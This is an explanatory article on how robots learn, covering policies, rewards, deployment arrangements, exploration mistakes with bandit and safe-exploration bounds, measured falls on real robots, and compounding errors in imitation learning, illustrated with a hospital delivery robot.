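# Errors autonomous robots make while learning, and standards that constrain learning systems

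## How robots learn and when the learning phase ends

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine acquires a skill from data or its own experience instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers use it to make robots walk, grasp objects, fold laundry and move among people. A robot that learns its behaviour will also learn some mistakes, and because the robot can move with force, a mistake can injure someone. Engineers have developed algorithms and tests that make such mistakes rarer. Legislators and standards bodies have also written rules, some of which depend on whether a machine can still change after its maker has sold it.

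A hospital delivery robot that carries medicines and linen has to learn how fast to drive and how close to pass people, such as hurrying nurses or patients on crutches. If it makes ten decisions a second around the clock, it makes 864,000 a day, and a fleet of 100 makes 86.4 million, so even a very rare kind of mistake has many chances to happen. Ten decisions a second is an ordinary pace. In Helix, the control system of Figure AI's humanoid robots, one network interprets the scene seven to nine times a second and another sends commands to the joints 200 times a second, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026).

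### Why designers use learning at all

A programmer could write the corridor rules by hand, such as slowing down within two metres of a person and stopping for a bed, but would soon have to account for a child chasing a ball, a wet floor, or two porters who have stopped to talk and may or may not step aside. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy's research office, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) gave the usual reason for abandoning such lists, which is that robots in complex situations "cannot be programmed for all eventualities". They concluded that the robot must therefore learn the proper responses and should get better with practice.

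Their reasoning about battlefields also applies to civilian robots. Jiménez Schlegl, in *Learning in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, points out that a robot outside the factory cage works in a changing world that its makers only partly know and its sensors only partly capture. A manufacturer can give a household robot basic skills but can't know the layout of the home or the habits of the people who live there.

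A designer who hands part of the job to a learning process gives up some knowledge of what the machine will do. Lin and colleagues also argued that nobody can predict with reasonable certainty what a learning robot will learn, because designers who could predict it would simply program the robot that way. But designers often use learning when they can describe the result they want but not how to produce it. Everyone knows what a folded shirt looks like, for example, but hardly anyone could write down the finger movements that produce one. Sometimes designers use learning to save labour. Figure says that it replaced more than 109,000 lines of hand-written walking code with a network trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion data. How unpredictable a learned skill is will therefore vary from case to case, and testing can reduce the doubt.

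### Policy, reward and the main ways of learning

Learning changes the robot's policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. Researchers write the policy as π(a | o), the probability that the robot takes action *a* when it receives observation *o*. For the hospital robot, the observation might be camera images, distances to nearby objects and the robot's own speed, and the action would be a new speed and steering angle.

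Many current robots use a vision-language-action model as their policy. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further to turn camera pictures and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Most of the recent models have three to seven billion adjustable numbers, according to a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. Nobody can read a policy that large line by line. Jiménez Schlegl notes that what happens in the intermediate layers of deep networks is mostly opaque even to the person who trains them.

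A reward is a number that scores what the robot has just done. The designer decides what counts towards it. The hospital robot might earn points for each delivery and lose points for each pass that comes too close to somebody. In reinforcement learning the robot tries actions and adjusts its policy according to these scores. Its aim is the highest expected total over a whole run:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ]

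Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards at each step, and E is the average over all the ways a run might turn out. Because the total matters, an action with a high immediate reward can still be a poor choice. Speeding past a slow walker saves two seconds now but may leave the robot moving too fast for the next doorway. Learning algorithms therefore estimate a *value*, the total reward the robot can expect from its present situation onwards. They also need exploration, which means choosing an action whose result is uncertain in order to learn from it. A robot that never tries passing at 80 centimetres will have no direct evidence of what happens at that distance.

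In learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, a robot learns a task from a person who already knows how to do it. Hospital staff might steer the robot by remote control for a few weeks while it records its sensor readings and their actions. A training program then fits a policy to those pairs. With a robot arm, the teacher can also guide the arm through the movement by hand. If a teacher carries a glass of water along many different paths but always keeps it upright, the robot can learn that keeping the glass upright matters and that following an exact path does not. The amount of teaching varies widely. Kadam and Parsa cite a two-armed system that learned fine manipulation skills from 50 demonstrations, while the general-purpose model π0, from the US company Physical Intelligence, took about 10,000 hours of robot data. Helix used about 500 hours.

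Training in simulation takes place in a computer model of the robot and its surroundings. A virtual collision hurts nobody, and a computer can run many virtual corridors at once. Either of the previous methods can be used in simulation. Kadam and Parsa count 780,000 simulated runs in the training data of the humanoid model GR00T N1 and 7.2 million in that of another model, Qwen-VLA. Simulations can also be built from scans of real places. FieldAI (2026), which supplies robots to construction sites, mines and energy plants, says that its robots scan customers' sites as they work and that it uses the scans to build simulations for training and checking new policies.

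Developers often combine these methods, since demonstrations bring a policy close to a solution and reinforcement learning can then refine it. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence does this, with a method called RECAP:

1. The developers train a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and adapt it to one task, such as making espresso.
2. The robot attempts the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
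3. A second network learns from these records to estimate how far the robot is from finishing, which shows which actions went better than expected and which went worse.
4. The developers retrain the policy on all the data, good and bad, with a label that tells it which actions were the better ones. They can then ask it for actions of the better sort.

On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company had the resulting robot operate an espresso machine for 13 hours straight.

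### Three arrangements

A learning phase is any period in which experience changes the robot's policy. It can occur before release, after release or both, and the learning method does not determine when it ends.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer trains the policy, tests it and freezes it. A hospital robot then runs the same policy on its hundredth day as on its first, so patients encounter the policy that the testers examined. Some safety rules require freezing the policy. The robot still reacts to new situations, because a fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs.

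Newer models make it harder to say when learning has ended. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes a system called ICRT, which takes one to three demonstrations as part of its input and then performs the new task without retraining. The network's weights stay the same, yet the robot can do something it could not do before. Whether the policy counts as frozen depends on whether one looks at the weights or the behaviour, and a tester would do well to examine both.

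A second arrangement is to freeze the policy but replace it from time to time. The robots collect records as they work, engineers retrain the policy elsewhere, and the fleet receives the new version once it passes its tests. The learning phase resumes with each retraining, but the policy running on the robots doesn't change between releases.

In the third case, the robot learns while doing its real job. Its policy keeps changing, so there is no final version to test, and a patient may encounter a robot running a policy that did not exist an hour earlier.

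### What robots in use in 2025 and 2026 do

Robots are still usually trained on a fixed set of recorded examples. Kadam and Parsa call this kind of fine-tuning on the target robot the default, and say reinforcement learning from deployment has only recently become practical at scale. A policy trained on a fixed set of examples doesn't change until someone retrains it. Figure's robots, which sorted packages for eight hours in a livestream in May 2026, ran Helix entirely on their on-board computers. A frozen policy is enough for that, but on-board operation doesn't prove that the policy was frozen.

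The clearest commercial evidence is for periodic updates. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two customers, Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, and Weave, whose robots fold clothes, including at a laundromat in San Francisco. Both moved through successive versions of the same family of models. At Ultra, one robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy. People stepped in remotely for the rest, and their interventions supplied data for the next version. At Weave, adding the company's own records to the model's training cut repeated missed grasps by 42 per cent and human interventions by half. The companies reported these figures themselves and have an obvious interest in favourable results. There is less reason to doubt their account of how the robots learn, because they describe in some detail the cycle of working, recording data, retraining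 the model and releasing a new version.

Learning in operation has so far been limited to experiments and pilot projects. *SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, describes it most fully. AgiBot's researchers connected ten two-armed robots to one learning program in the cloud. Four robots restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. Each sent the program a record of what it did, and a person could take over when a robot was about to fail. The program continuously retrained a single shared policy and sent it back to the robots, usually within seconds or tens of seconds. The robots switched to the new version only at safe moments, such as between attempts, so that the policy did not change during a movement.

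Learning on the job is attractive to manufacturers because it can raise success rates quickly. After three hours, the best version succeeded in 94 to 98 per cent of attempts, depending on the task. In a separate test on a weaker starting policy, another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate from about 58 to 61 per cent, while three hours of learning on the job raised it from 57 to 80. Learning was also faster with more robots. Four robots reached 80 per cent on the grocery task in 72 minutes, while a single robot took 174.

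This trial used boxes and T-shirts, and the researchers measured success and speed rather than harm to bystanders. If the hospital's fleet used this design, all 100 robots would share one policy, so a change learned in one corridor, good or bad, could reach all of them within about a minute of the program sending it out.

Commercial claims go further than the published evidence. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) reports the company's claim that its robots learned new assembly skills in tens of minutes on a pilot production line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, and completed every task over extended operation. AgiBot describes "stable deployment" after training and fast retraining when the product changes, which could mean either constant learning or a short learning phase at each changeover. Reimagine Robotics, founded by former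 leaders of Google DeepMind's applied robotics team, markets learning on the job more explicitly. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026), based on a company release, reports that workers show a robot a task, watch it try and correct it on the spot. The company's robots tend 3D printers overnight at a plastics business and help to take apart used hard drives. Because workers teach the robots on the shop floor, the learning phase takes place in the workplace, even if each lesson lasts only a few minutes.

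So a buyer in 2026 would most likely get a policy that stays fixed between updates, though several companies are working to make updates more frequent. Once the interval shrinks from months to seconds, the second arrangement effectively becomes the third.

Freezing a policy stops the robot from learning but does not correct what it has already learned badly. A learning-phase error is a harmful or wrong action that results from exploration, incomplete learning or a learned change. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such errors are unavoidable in machines that learn. A design defect, by contrast, is a flaw in the intended design and is present in every unit built to it.

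## Why trial and error produces mistakes

Poor data or a badly chosen reward causes some errors during learning. Others would occur even if both were perfect, because a robot that learns by trial and error has to try actions before anyone knows how they will turn out. Mathematicians have worked out roughly how many mistakes such learning must involve for simple problems, but their results are much less reassuring when a single mistake can be irreversible.

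### Random exploration

The simplest way to explore is to pick an action at random every so often. Suppose the hospital delivery robot does this for 1 per cent of its decisions. At ten decisions a second, it takes 360 random actions an hour. Most will do no harm, since each lasts a tenth of a second and the next decision usually corrects it. But the robot picks these actions without regard to where it is, so it is as likely to swerve beside a patient on crutches as in an empty corridor.

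Single random actions also teach the robot little about anything that takes time. Passing somebody at an unusual distance might take 20 decisions in a row, and a robot that randomises one decision in a hundred will almost never randomise 20 in a row. Designers can instead vary whole manoeuvres or add a little noise to every movement, though noise has its own risks. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot with such noise and put a filter between the policy and the joints, because unfiltered early movements were jittery enough to endanger the robot.

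Cutting exploration as far as possible can cause more mistakes. Suppose a robot has two ways of passing people in a corridor. It can wait behind them until there is room, which works 99 per cent of the time, or move to the far side, which works 95 per cent of the time. A failure means that somebody has to jump out of the way. The robot isn't given these rates and has to estimate them from its own record.

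If waiting happens to fail on the first attempt, a robot that always picks the option with the better record will drop it and may never try it again. If the robot instead chose at random in 1 per cent of passes, it would try waiting about once every 200 passes. Waiting would need about 20 tries to overtake the other method's record, which would take about 4,000 passes. The one unlucky trial would therefore lead to about 160 extra failures, because the robot would mostly use the worse method during those passes.

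### The least exploration a good learner can do

Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1930s, originally for a doctor who has several treatments of unknown value and wants to cure as many patients as possible. They call it the multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on how often a good learner must pick an inferior option. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the distribution with largest mean*, set out the bound, which for options that either succeed or fail is:

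lim inf E[N(T)] / ln T ≥ 1 / d(p, q), as T → ∞

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here N(T) is the number of times the learner picks the inferior option in T rounds, and E is the average over all the ways the rounds might go. The inferior option succeeds with probability *p* and the best one with probability *q*. The quantity *d*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence an average try of the inferior option gives that its success rate is *p* rather than *q*. For the hospital robot and 10,000 passes:

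d(0.95, 0.99) = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.01) ≈ 0.0413

ln(10,000) / 0.0413 ≈ 9.21 / 0.0413 ≈ 223

So the robot would use the worse method about 223 times. Each of those attempts is four percentage points more likely to fail, which adds about nine failures to the roughly 100 that would occur if the robot always used the better method.

The proof compares two possible worlds, one where moving over works 95 per cent of the time and one where it works slightly more than 99 per cent of the time and is the better method. A learner that has to do well in both must gather enough evidence to tell them apart, which it can do only by moving over. A wrong conclusion would lead to more failures when more passes lie ahead, so the evidence required grows with ln T. Dividing the required evidence by the evidence from each try gives the bound.

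The bound applies only to learners that do well whatever the true success rates are, meaning that their regret (the total reward they lose by not always choosing the best option) grows more slowly than any positive power of T. A designer can escape the bound by forbidding the robot to move over at all. This prevents exploratory mistakes if the designer has guessed right, but if the guess is wrong, the robot will never collect the data that would reveal it.

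The bound is also asymptotic. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) states it with a correction term that vanishes only as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so 223 is not a guaranteed minimum for 10,000 passes. The numbers here only illustrate how the mistakes arise. Real passes are also less uniform than pulls on a slot machine, and the robot's actions affect the situations it meets next. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes extensions of the bound in that direction, to controlled Markov chains and reinforcement learning.

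The number of extra failures can rise as the options become more alike, because the robot needs far more tries to notice the difference. If the worse method worked 98 per cent of the time instead of 95, the same calculation would give about 2,350 tries and 24 extra failures. Kaufmann and Garivier warn that for very similar options the bound gives little information about any realistic number of rounds.

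They also describe rules that match the bound in the long run. For each option, such a rule works out the highest success rate that the option's record still makes plausible, then picks the option with the highest figure. If moving over has succeeded in 19 of 20 passes, its true rate could still quite possibly be 99 per cent, so the robot tries it again. The plausible range narrows with more tries, and once its top falls below 99 per cent, the robot mostly stops using that method. It still tries it occasionally, because the rule requires stronger evidence against a method as the number of passes grows.

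Over a long period, this uses the worse method far less often than exploring at a fixed rate. A robot that randomised 1 per cent of its passes would use the worse method about 5,000 times in a million passes, while the bound gives about 335. Sharing experience also reduces failures. If the hospital's 100 robots each learned alone for 10,000 passes, the bound would suggest about 22,300 uses of the worse method in total and about 890 extra failures. With a single shared policy, the same million passes would involve about 335 uses of the worse method and 13 extra failures. This is a good argument for fleet learning of the kind AgiBot tested.

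All these figures are averages, and an unlucky robot can do much worse. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) examines learners that match the bound on average. When such a learner has two options, the chance that it picks the worse one nearly every time falls no faster than a power of the number of rounds, which is much slower than an exponential fall. A manufacturer with many robots learning separately should therefore expect a few to make far more mistakes than the average suggests.

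### Irreversible harm

In the bandit problem, each round starts afresh, so a failure affects only the round in which it happens. A robot that falls down a stairwell may be unable to continue, and a patient with a broken hip won't recover before the next delivery. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most guarantees for exploring robots assume ergodicity, which means that a suitable policy can get the robot from any situation to any other, so no mistake is final. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly violates this assumption because it can't get itself back into the air. Moldovan and Abbeel argued that most physical systems would break before they had explored much, though researchers had tended to treat ergodicity as a harmless technicality.

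Their alternative is to let the robot explore only in ways from which it can probably return. Imagine that somebody may recall the robot at an unpredictable moment. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the robot gets home after the recall) ≥ δ

The designer chooses δ, and the probability averages over every possibility in the robot's model of its surroundings. The robot must use one return policy for all of these possibilities, so knowing that some way back exists isn't enough. A robot that goes through a self-locking door knowing that one of two exits is open, but not which, may choose the wrong one and get stuck.

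Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replaced δ-safety with a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but that also rules out some safe moves.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of real Martian terrain. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so any crater could trap it. An ordinary exploration program soon drove it into a crater, where it got stuck. The safe program had to keep the rover's chance of getting home at or above a set probability, δ. The researchers scored each program by how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain. The ordinary program scored 3,214, while the safe one scored 7,680 with δ at 0.98 and 35,975 with δ at 0.7. The safe program scored higher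 because the rover could keep moving. However, no exploration was possible with δ at 1, and a δ of 0.7 accepts up to a 30 per cent chance of never getting home.

The method depends on the robot's model being roughly right. If the model leaves out wet floors, a δ of 0.98 does not protect against them. The robot must also be able to learn about a place before entering it, as the rover did by measuring slopes from a distance, and Moldovan and Abbeel regard this as critical. A further difficulty in a hospital is that returning home shows only that the robot has survived. A robot that knocks somebody over and then drives back to its charging station passes the test unless the designer also counts the collision as irreversible.

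Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general and gloomier result. They considered an agent that has to cope with every computable environment, meaning roughly any world that a computer program could simulate. They call the agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world, it ends up doing as well as it possibly can from its current position:

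V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1, as time goes on

Suppose that, in any computable environment, the value of an agent's policy given everything that has happened so far converges to the value of the best policy. Any event will then eventually either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. An agent with any real freedom to act can nearly always find a way to destroy itself, which is why Cohen and colleagues call losing that ability incapacitation.

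Suppose the agent has driven down the stairs ten times, with poor results, and stops. There is a possible world, identical to the real one in everything observed so far, in which the eleventh attempt brings the maximum reward for ever after. An agent that is certain to do well in every possible world can't ignore that possibility, so it must try again. The same reasoning applies after each further attempt, so the agent repeats without limit everything that it keeps having the chance to do. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying it, the chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If ε is one in a thousand, that chance is below 1 per cent after 5,000 attempts.

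The proof applies equally to events other than destruction, such as a collision with a patient. The optimality guarantee still holds after a disaster, because the definition compares the agent with the best policy available from its current state. Once a robot has fallen down the stairs, even the best policy achieves very little.

The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to collect nearly the maximum reward for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. If there were such a way and the agent could recognise it, the agent could stop exploring, which would amount to freezing its policy. For all known agents of this kind, the result holds even without the assumption.

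Trial and error can lead to optimal behavior if the designer no longer requires the agent to succeed in every computable world. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that policies which eventually become optimal exist for ergodic environments. The agent can try everything in these environments and recover, but only because the assumption of ergodicity rules out irreversible mistakes.

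A designer can instead give up the guarantee of optimality. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that weighs the likely benefit of each experiment. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% chance that this step will never come. At the start, trying the second action is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the first. After a failed try at step 100, the odds are 102 to 1 against the second action ever giving a reward, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent reasonably stops trying it, at the risk of missing the reward if it does become available. Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, and proved that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

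The theorem means that a manufacturer can't honestly guarantee both that a robot will find the best behaviour in any surroundings and that it will never do the worst thing it can. It doesn't predict that a particular delivery robot will wreck itself, because no real robot runs for ever or has to cope with every computable world.

### Mistakes counted during training on real robots

Mistakes are easiest to count in walking robots, because a fall is easy to recognise. Bohlinger and colleagues trained a 60-centimetre-long robot to walk by trial and error, without first training it in simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) describes a more protected setup, in which the robot had first learned in simulation and a separate recovery policy took over when it was about to fall.

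| Study | Robot and task | Training on the real robot | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohlinger and colleagues | 12 kg four-legged robot, walking | Five runs of 17 to 40 minutes | 15 to 43 per run |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* | Legged robot, energy-saving gait | 45 minutes | None |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* | Same project, walking with feet close together | 29 minutes | None |
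| *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* | Same project, balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 |

On the most favourable reading of the first row, 15 falls in 40 minutes, the robot fell every two minutes and 40 seconds on average. Bohlinger and colleagues note that someone has to help the robot after each fall and that a fall can damage it. The difference between the two projects is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how much simulation and the recovery policy each contributed. The tasks also differed, and the second project began with a robot that could already walk.

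A robot that rarely falls while learning may still need human help. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), a four-legged robot called Minitaur practised walking forwards and backwards in an area of five metres by two. In one run a person had to reset it twice, both times because it was stuck in a corner.

Mistakes usually become rarer as training goes on, though not steadily. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk in about 20 minutes. At first it mostly shuffled backwards. After five minutes it could inch forward unsteadily, and by ten it was taking large steps but had not learned to keep its balance. It took 15 minutes to settle into a more careful gait that kept it upright. A robot that has just learned to move faster may therefore be more likely to fall than one that can barely move.

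Measured error rates for early and late training are harder to find. In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a simulated car in two-lane traffic collided in about 14.5 per cent of training runs, and in 3.46 per cent of trials after its policy had settled. The remaining collisions happened mainly because the car could not tell what other drivers intended, so more practice of the same kind would probably not have prevented them.

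Researchers working with robot arms more often measure how much a person has to intervene. *Res-HIL* (2026) reports the share of training time during which a person controlled an arm that was learning to put a peg in a hole. On an easy version of the task, the arm succeeded in over 90 per cent of attempts within a few minutes, and the person controlled it for a smaller share of the time as training went on. On a harder version, the person had to help for longer.

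These figures are a poor substitute for a count of errors. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight people, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress. But a stuck robot usually does no harm, and a robot moving quickly towards an accident may look as though it is doing well. The corrections were also unreliable, since the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases.

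Human interventions can also fall for reasons other than the robot making fewer mistakes. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57 per cent fewer interventions than with earlier methods on real manipulation tasks, and a gain of 8.6 per cent in average success. It uses a program that detects unproductive exploration and steers the robot out of it, so some of the trouble still occurs but a machine corrects it instead of a person. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), counts the steps under human control, which gives a long rescue more weight than a short one. It measures success only after training has ended, but a hospital deciding whether a robot may learn among patients would need to know what happened during training.

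### Moving exploration off the real robot

Developers can reasonably reply that simulation, demonstrations and records from other robots can replace most exploration on a real one. The bandit arithmetic supports this. The bound suggests roughly 335 uses of the worse method in a million passes, and about two thirds of them fall within the first 10,000. If the hospital robot made those first 10,000 passes in an accurate simulation, patients would be spared most of its exploratory mistakes.

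In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), Hu, Shi and colleagues trained a small humanoid in 1,000 varied simulated environments before letting it walk on a real treadmill. On the treadmill, they froze the policy network and adjusted only a small set of numbers describing the robot's physical surroundings. A robot arm held the humanoid up with elastic ropes and gradually gave it less support. After 20 minutes, the humanoid walked twice as fast as it had straight out of simulation.

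Both too little and too much support from the arm caused problems. With little support from the start, the humanoid fell often in the early stages and learned more slowly. With generous support throughout, it learned quickly but relied on the ropes, and its performance collapsed once the researchers lowered the arm. A robot that is protected from its mistakes while learning can therefore fail when the protection is removed.

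People can sometimes correct a mistake before the robot moves. *Training in Deployment* (2026) mentions RoboPocket, a system that uses augmented reality to show a person the path the robot would take and collects corrections without the robot having to follow it.

Simulation can miss important errors because it differs from reality. In one design that Bohlinger and colleagues tested, the policy only adjusted a built-in trotting rhythm. The simulated robot never fell during training, but the real robot fell 38 times in one run and 39 in another.

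Demonstrations give a robot few mistakes to learn from, because people mostly show it what works. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) wanted a drone to learn what a coming collision looks like, and judged that neither a small set of expert flights nor a simulator would teach it well enough. They built a drone and crashed it 11,500 times, then used data from the crashes and from safe flight to train a policy that could steer through cluttered rooms with people moving about. Nobody could collect data on collisions with hospital patients this way, so a delivery robot has to learn about them from substitutes for real collisions.

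Even a robot that starts with a good policy has to depart from it to improve. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, a robot balancing on two legs managed two jumps with the policy it had learned in simulation and up to four after practising in the real world. Of the paper's three tasks, this was the only one in which the robot fell during practice. The evidence a robot has gathered also holds only while its surroundings stay much the same. If a hospital moves its physiotherapy clinic to another floor, corridors that used to carry mostly porters will fill with people on crutches, and a robot that is still learning will have to test its ways of passing again.

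## Errors from examples, rewards and later experience

A robot can learn dangerous habits without exploring. If it copies people, it learns whatever their examples contain, including mistakes, and if it learns from a reward, it learns whatever raises the score, even when that is unsafe. These errors can be harder to notice than exploratory ones, such as a random swerve, because the robot carries them out as smoothly as everything else it does.

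### Unrepresentative examples

Suppose hospital staff steer the delivery robot by remote control for two weeks, during day shifts only. The recordings will include thousands of encounters with nurses and porters but very few with patients walking alone at night. The training program fits a policy to these recordings, and at night the robot applies it to people who move quite differently.

Learning theory has a guarantee that seems to cover such cases. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a program receives random examples and must find a rule that is nearly always right:

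P(error(h) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, where error(h) = P(h(x) ≠ c(x))

Here *h* is the learned rule, *c* is the correct one and *x* is a randomly drawn situation. The designer chooses ε, the highest acceptable error rate, and δ, the acceptable chance that an unlucky set of examples leads to a rule with a higher error rate. A problem is PAC-learnable if a program can meet any such limits with a reasonable amount of computation.

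Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, asked whether a manufacturer could certify a learning robot on this basis, as part of an argument about who should answer for the damage it causes. They noted that the guarantee limits how often the rule is wrong but not how bad the errors are. Suppose ε is 0.001. One policy makes the hospital robot stop needlessly in one encounter in a thousand. Another makes it treat people on crutches, who account for one encounter in a thousand, as if they could jump aside. Both policies satisfy the guarantee, but the first only delays deliveries, while the second endangers every patient on crutches the robot meets.

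A designer could instead limit the average harm, for example by counting a collision as 10,000 needless stops. Keeping the average below 0.001 stops per encounter would then limit the robot to one collision in ten million encounters. That is a better target, but no hospital could collect enough examples of collisions for the robot to learn it directly.

The guarantee also holds only if the examples come from the same mixture of situations that the robot will meet at work. Marino and Tamburrini add that the examples must be free of errors and that the rules available to the learner must include a close approximation of the right one. They say designers often can't check either condition. In practice, developers select examples, hold some back for a test and treat a good result as evidence that the policy will do well elsewhere. But test examples from the same day shifts have the same gap as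 the training examples. Marino and Tamburrini consider the assumption that examples are representative as hard to justify as induction itself, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones.

Tests of bridges and medicines also rely on induction, but a bridge engineer has a theory of what matters, such as load, wind and corrosion, and can test the extremes of each. The developer of a large neural network often doesn't know which features of a scene the policy depends on, and so doesn't know which variations to test.

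Adding more examples of the same kind may not help. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to take over a retractor, the instrument that holds a surgical wound open, from a surgeon. One version learned from 500 demonstrations, each with a different grasp position, and grasped the retractor in 78 per cent of 50 trials on a model abdomen. Another learned from 750 demonstrations that covered only 250 positions, and did so in 58 per cent. The difference is only just statistically significant, but the larger set also included practice in recovering from errors, which should have helped.

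### How copying errors compound

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a policy to recordings and involves no further contact with the teacher. If the staff always steered the hospital robot down the middle of the corridor, the recordings contain no views from 20 centimetres nearer the wall. When a small steering error takes the robot there, its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take it further off course.

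Ross and Bagnell proved a worst-case bound for this problem in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the total expected cost over T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. The expert's policy is π* and the robot's is π. ε is the probability that the robot chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert encounters. For an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, which is ten seconds of driving for the hospital robot, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10. If each mistake added cost only at the step where it happened, the limit would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

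*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short explanation of why the bound grows with the square of the number of steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the robot never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Over 100 steps, the expected loss is about 4.9, which is half the bound but 49 times the loss without compounding. About 90 per cent of runs contain no mistake, and in the rest the robot loses about half the run on average. Over 1,000 steps, the bound reaches 1,000, which is the highest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

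The loss is smaller when somebody could put a mistake right. Ross and colleagues show that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

In this version, ε is the error rate in the situations the robot itself gets into, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If a nurse could always bring the robot back on course with at most three steps added, the extra cost over 100 steps would be at most 0.3. If a wrong action can send the robot down the stairs, *u* can be as large as 100, and the bound returns to 10.

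To get a low error rate in the robot's own situations, the teacher has to provide examples from them. Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it leads to.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the new examples to all the old ones, retrain the policy and repeat.

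The robot that drifted towards the wall now has examples of how to get back to the middle. DAgger does not always help, though. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, a learner that can query the expert during training does no better than behaviour cloning. This fits the second bound, because a correction comes too late when one mistake ruins the rest of the run.

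For robots, the T² bound may be too optimistic. It assumes that the learner usually picks exactly the expert's action, which is possible when choosing between left and right but not when choosing a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. The expert's way of controlling each system would destabilise the other, so a learner that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them.

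In a simulation of such a system, sending random commands or none at all eventually worked better than any of the learned policies. The researchers built the system to be difficult, and their result for stable systems covers only simple policies that react smoothly to the current situation. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, as many robot policies now do, can avoid the problem, and even plain behaviour cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method can succeed in the worst case using only the expert's recordings.

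### What corrections teach

In practice, a person usually takes over when the robot gets into trouble, and the developers retrain the policy on these corrections. The gains can be large. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports that average progress on two tasks, folding a box and hanging up a jacket, rose from 6.8 per cent of the task to 50.7 per cent after one round of corrections and 79.8 per cent after two. Each round let the robot get further into the task, so people could correct mistakes it had not got far enough to make before. *Recova* (2026) reports that corrections raised mean success from 23.8 to 77.5 per cent. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight recorded episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth.

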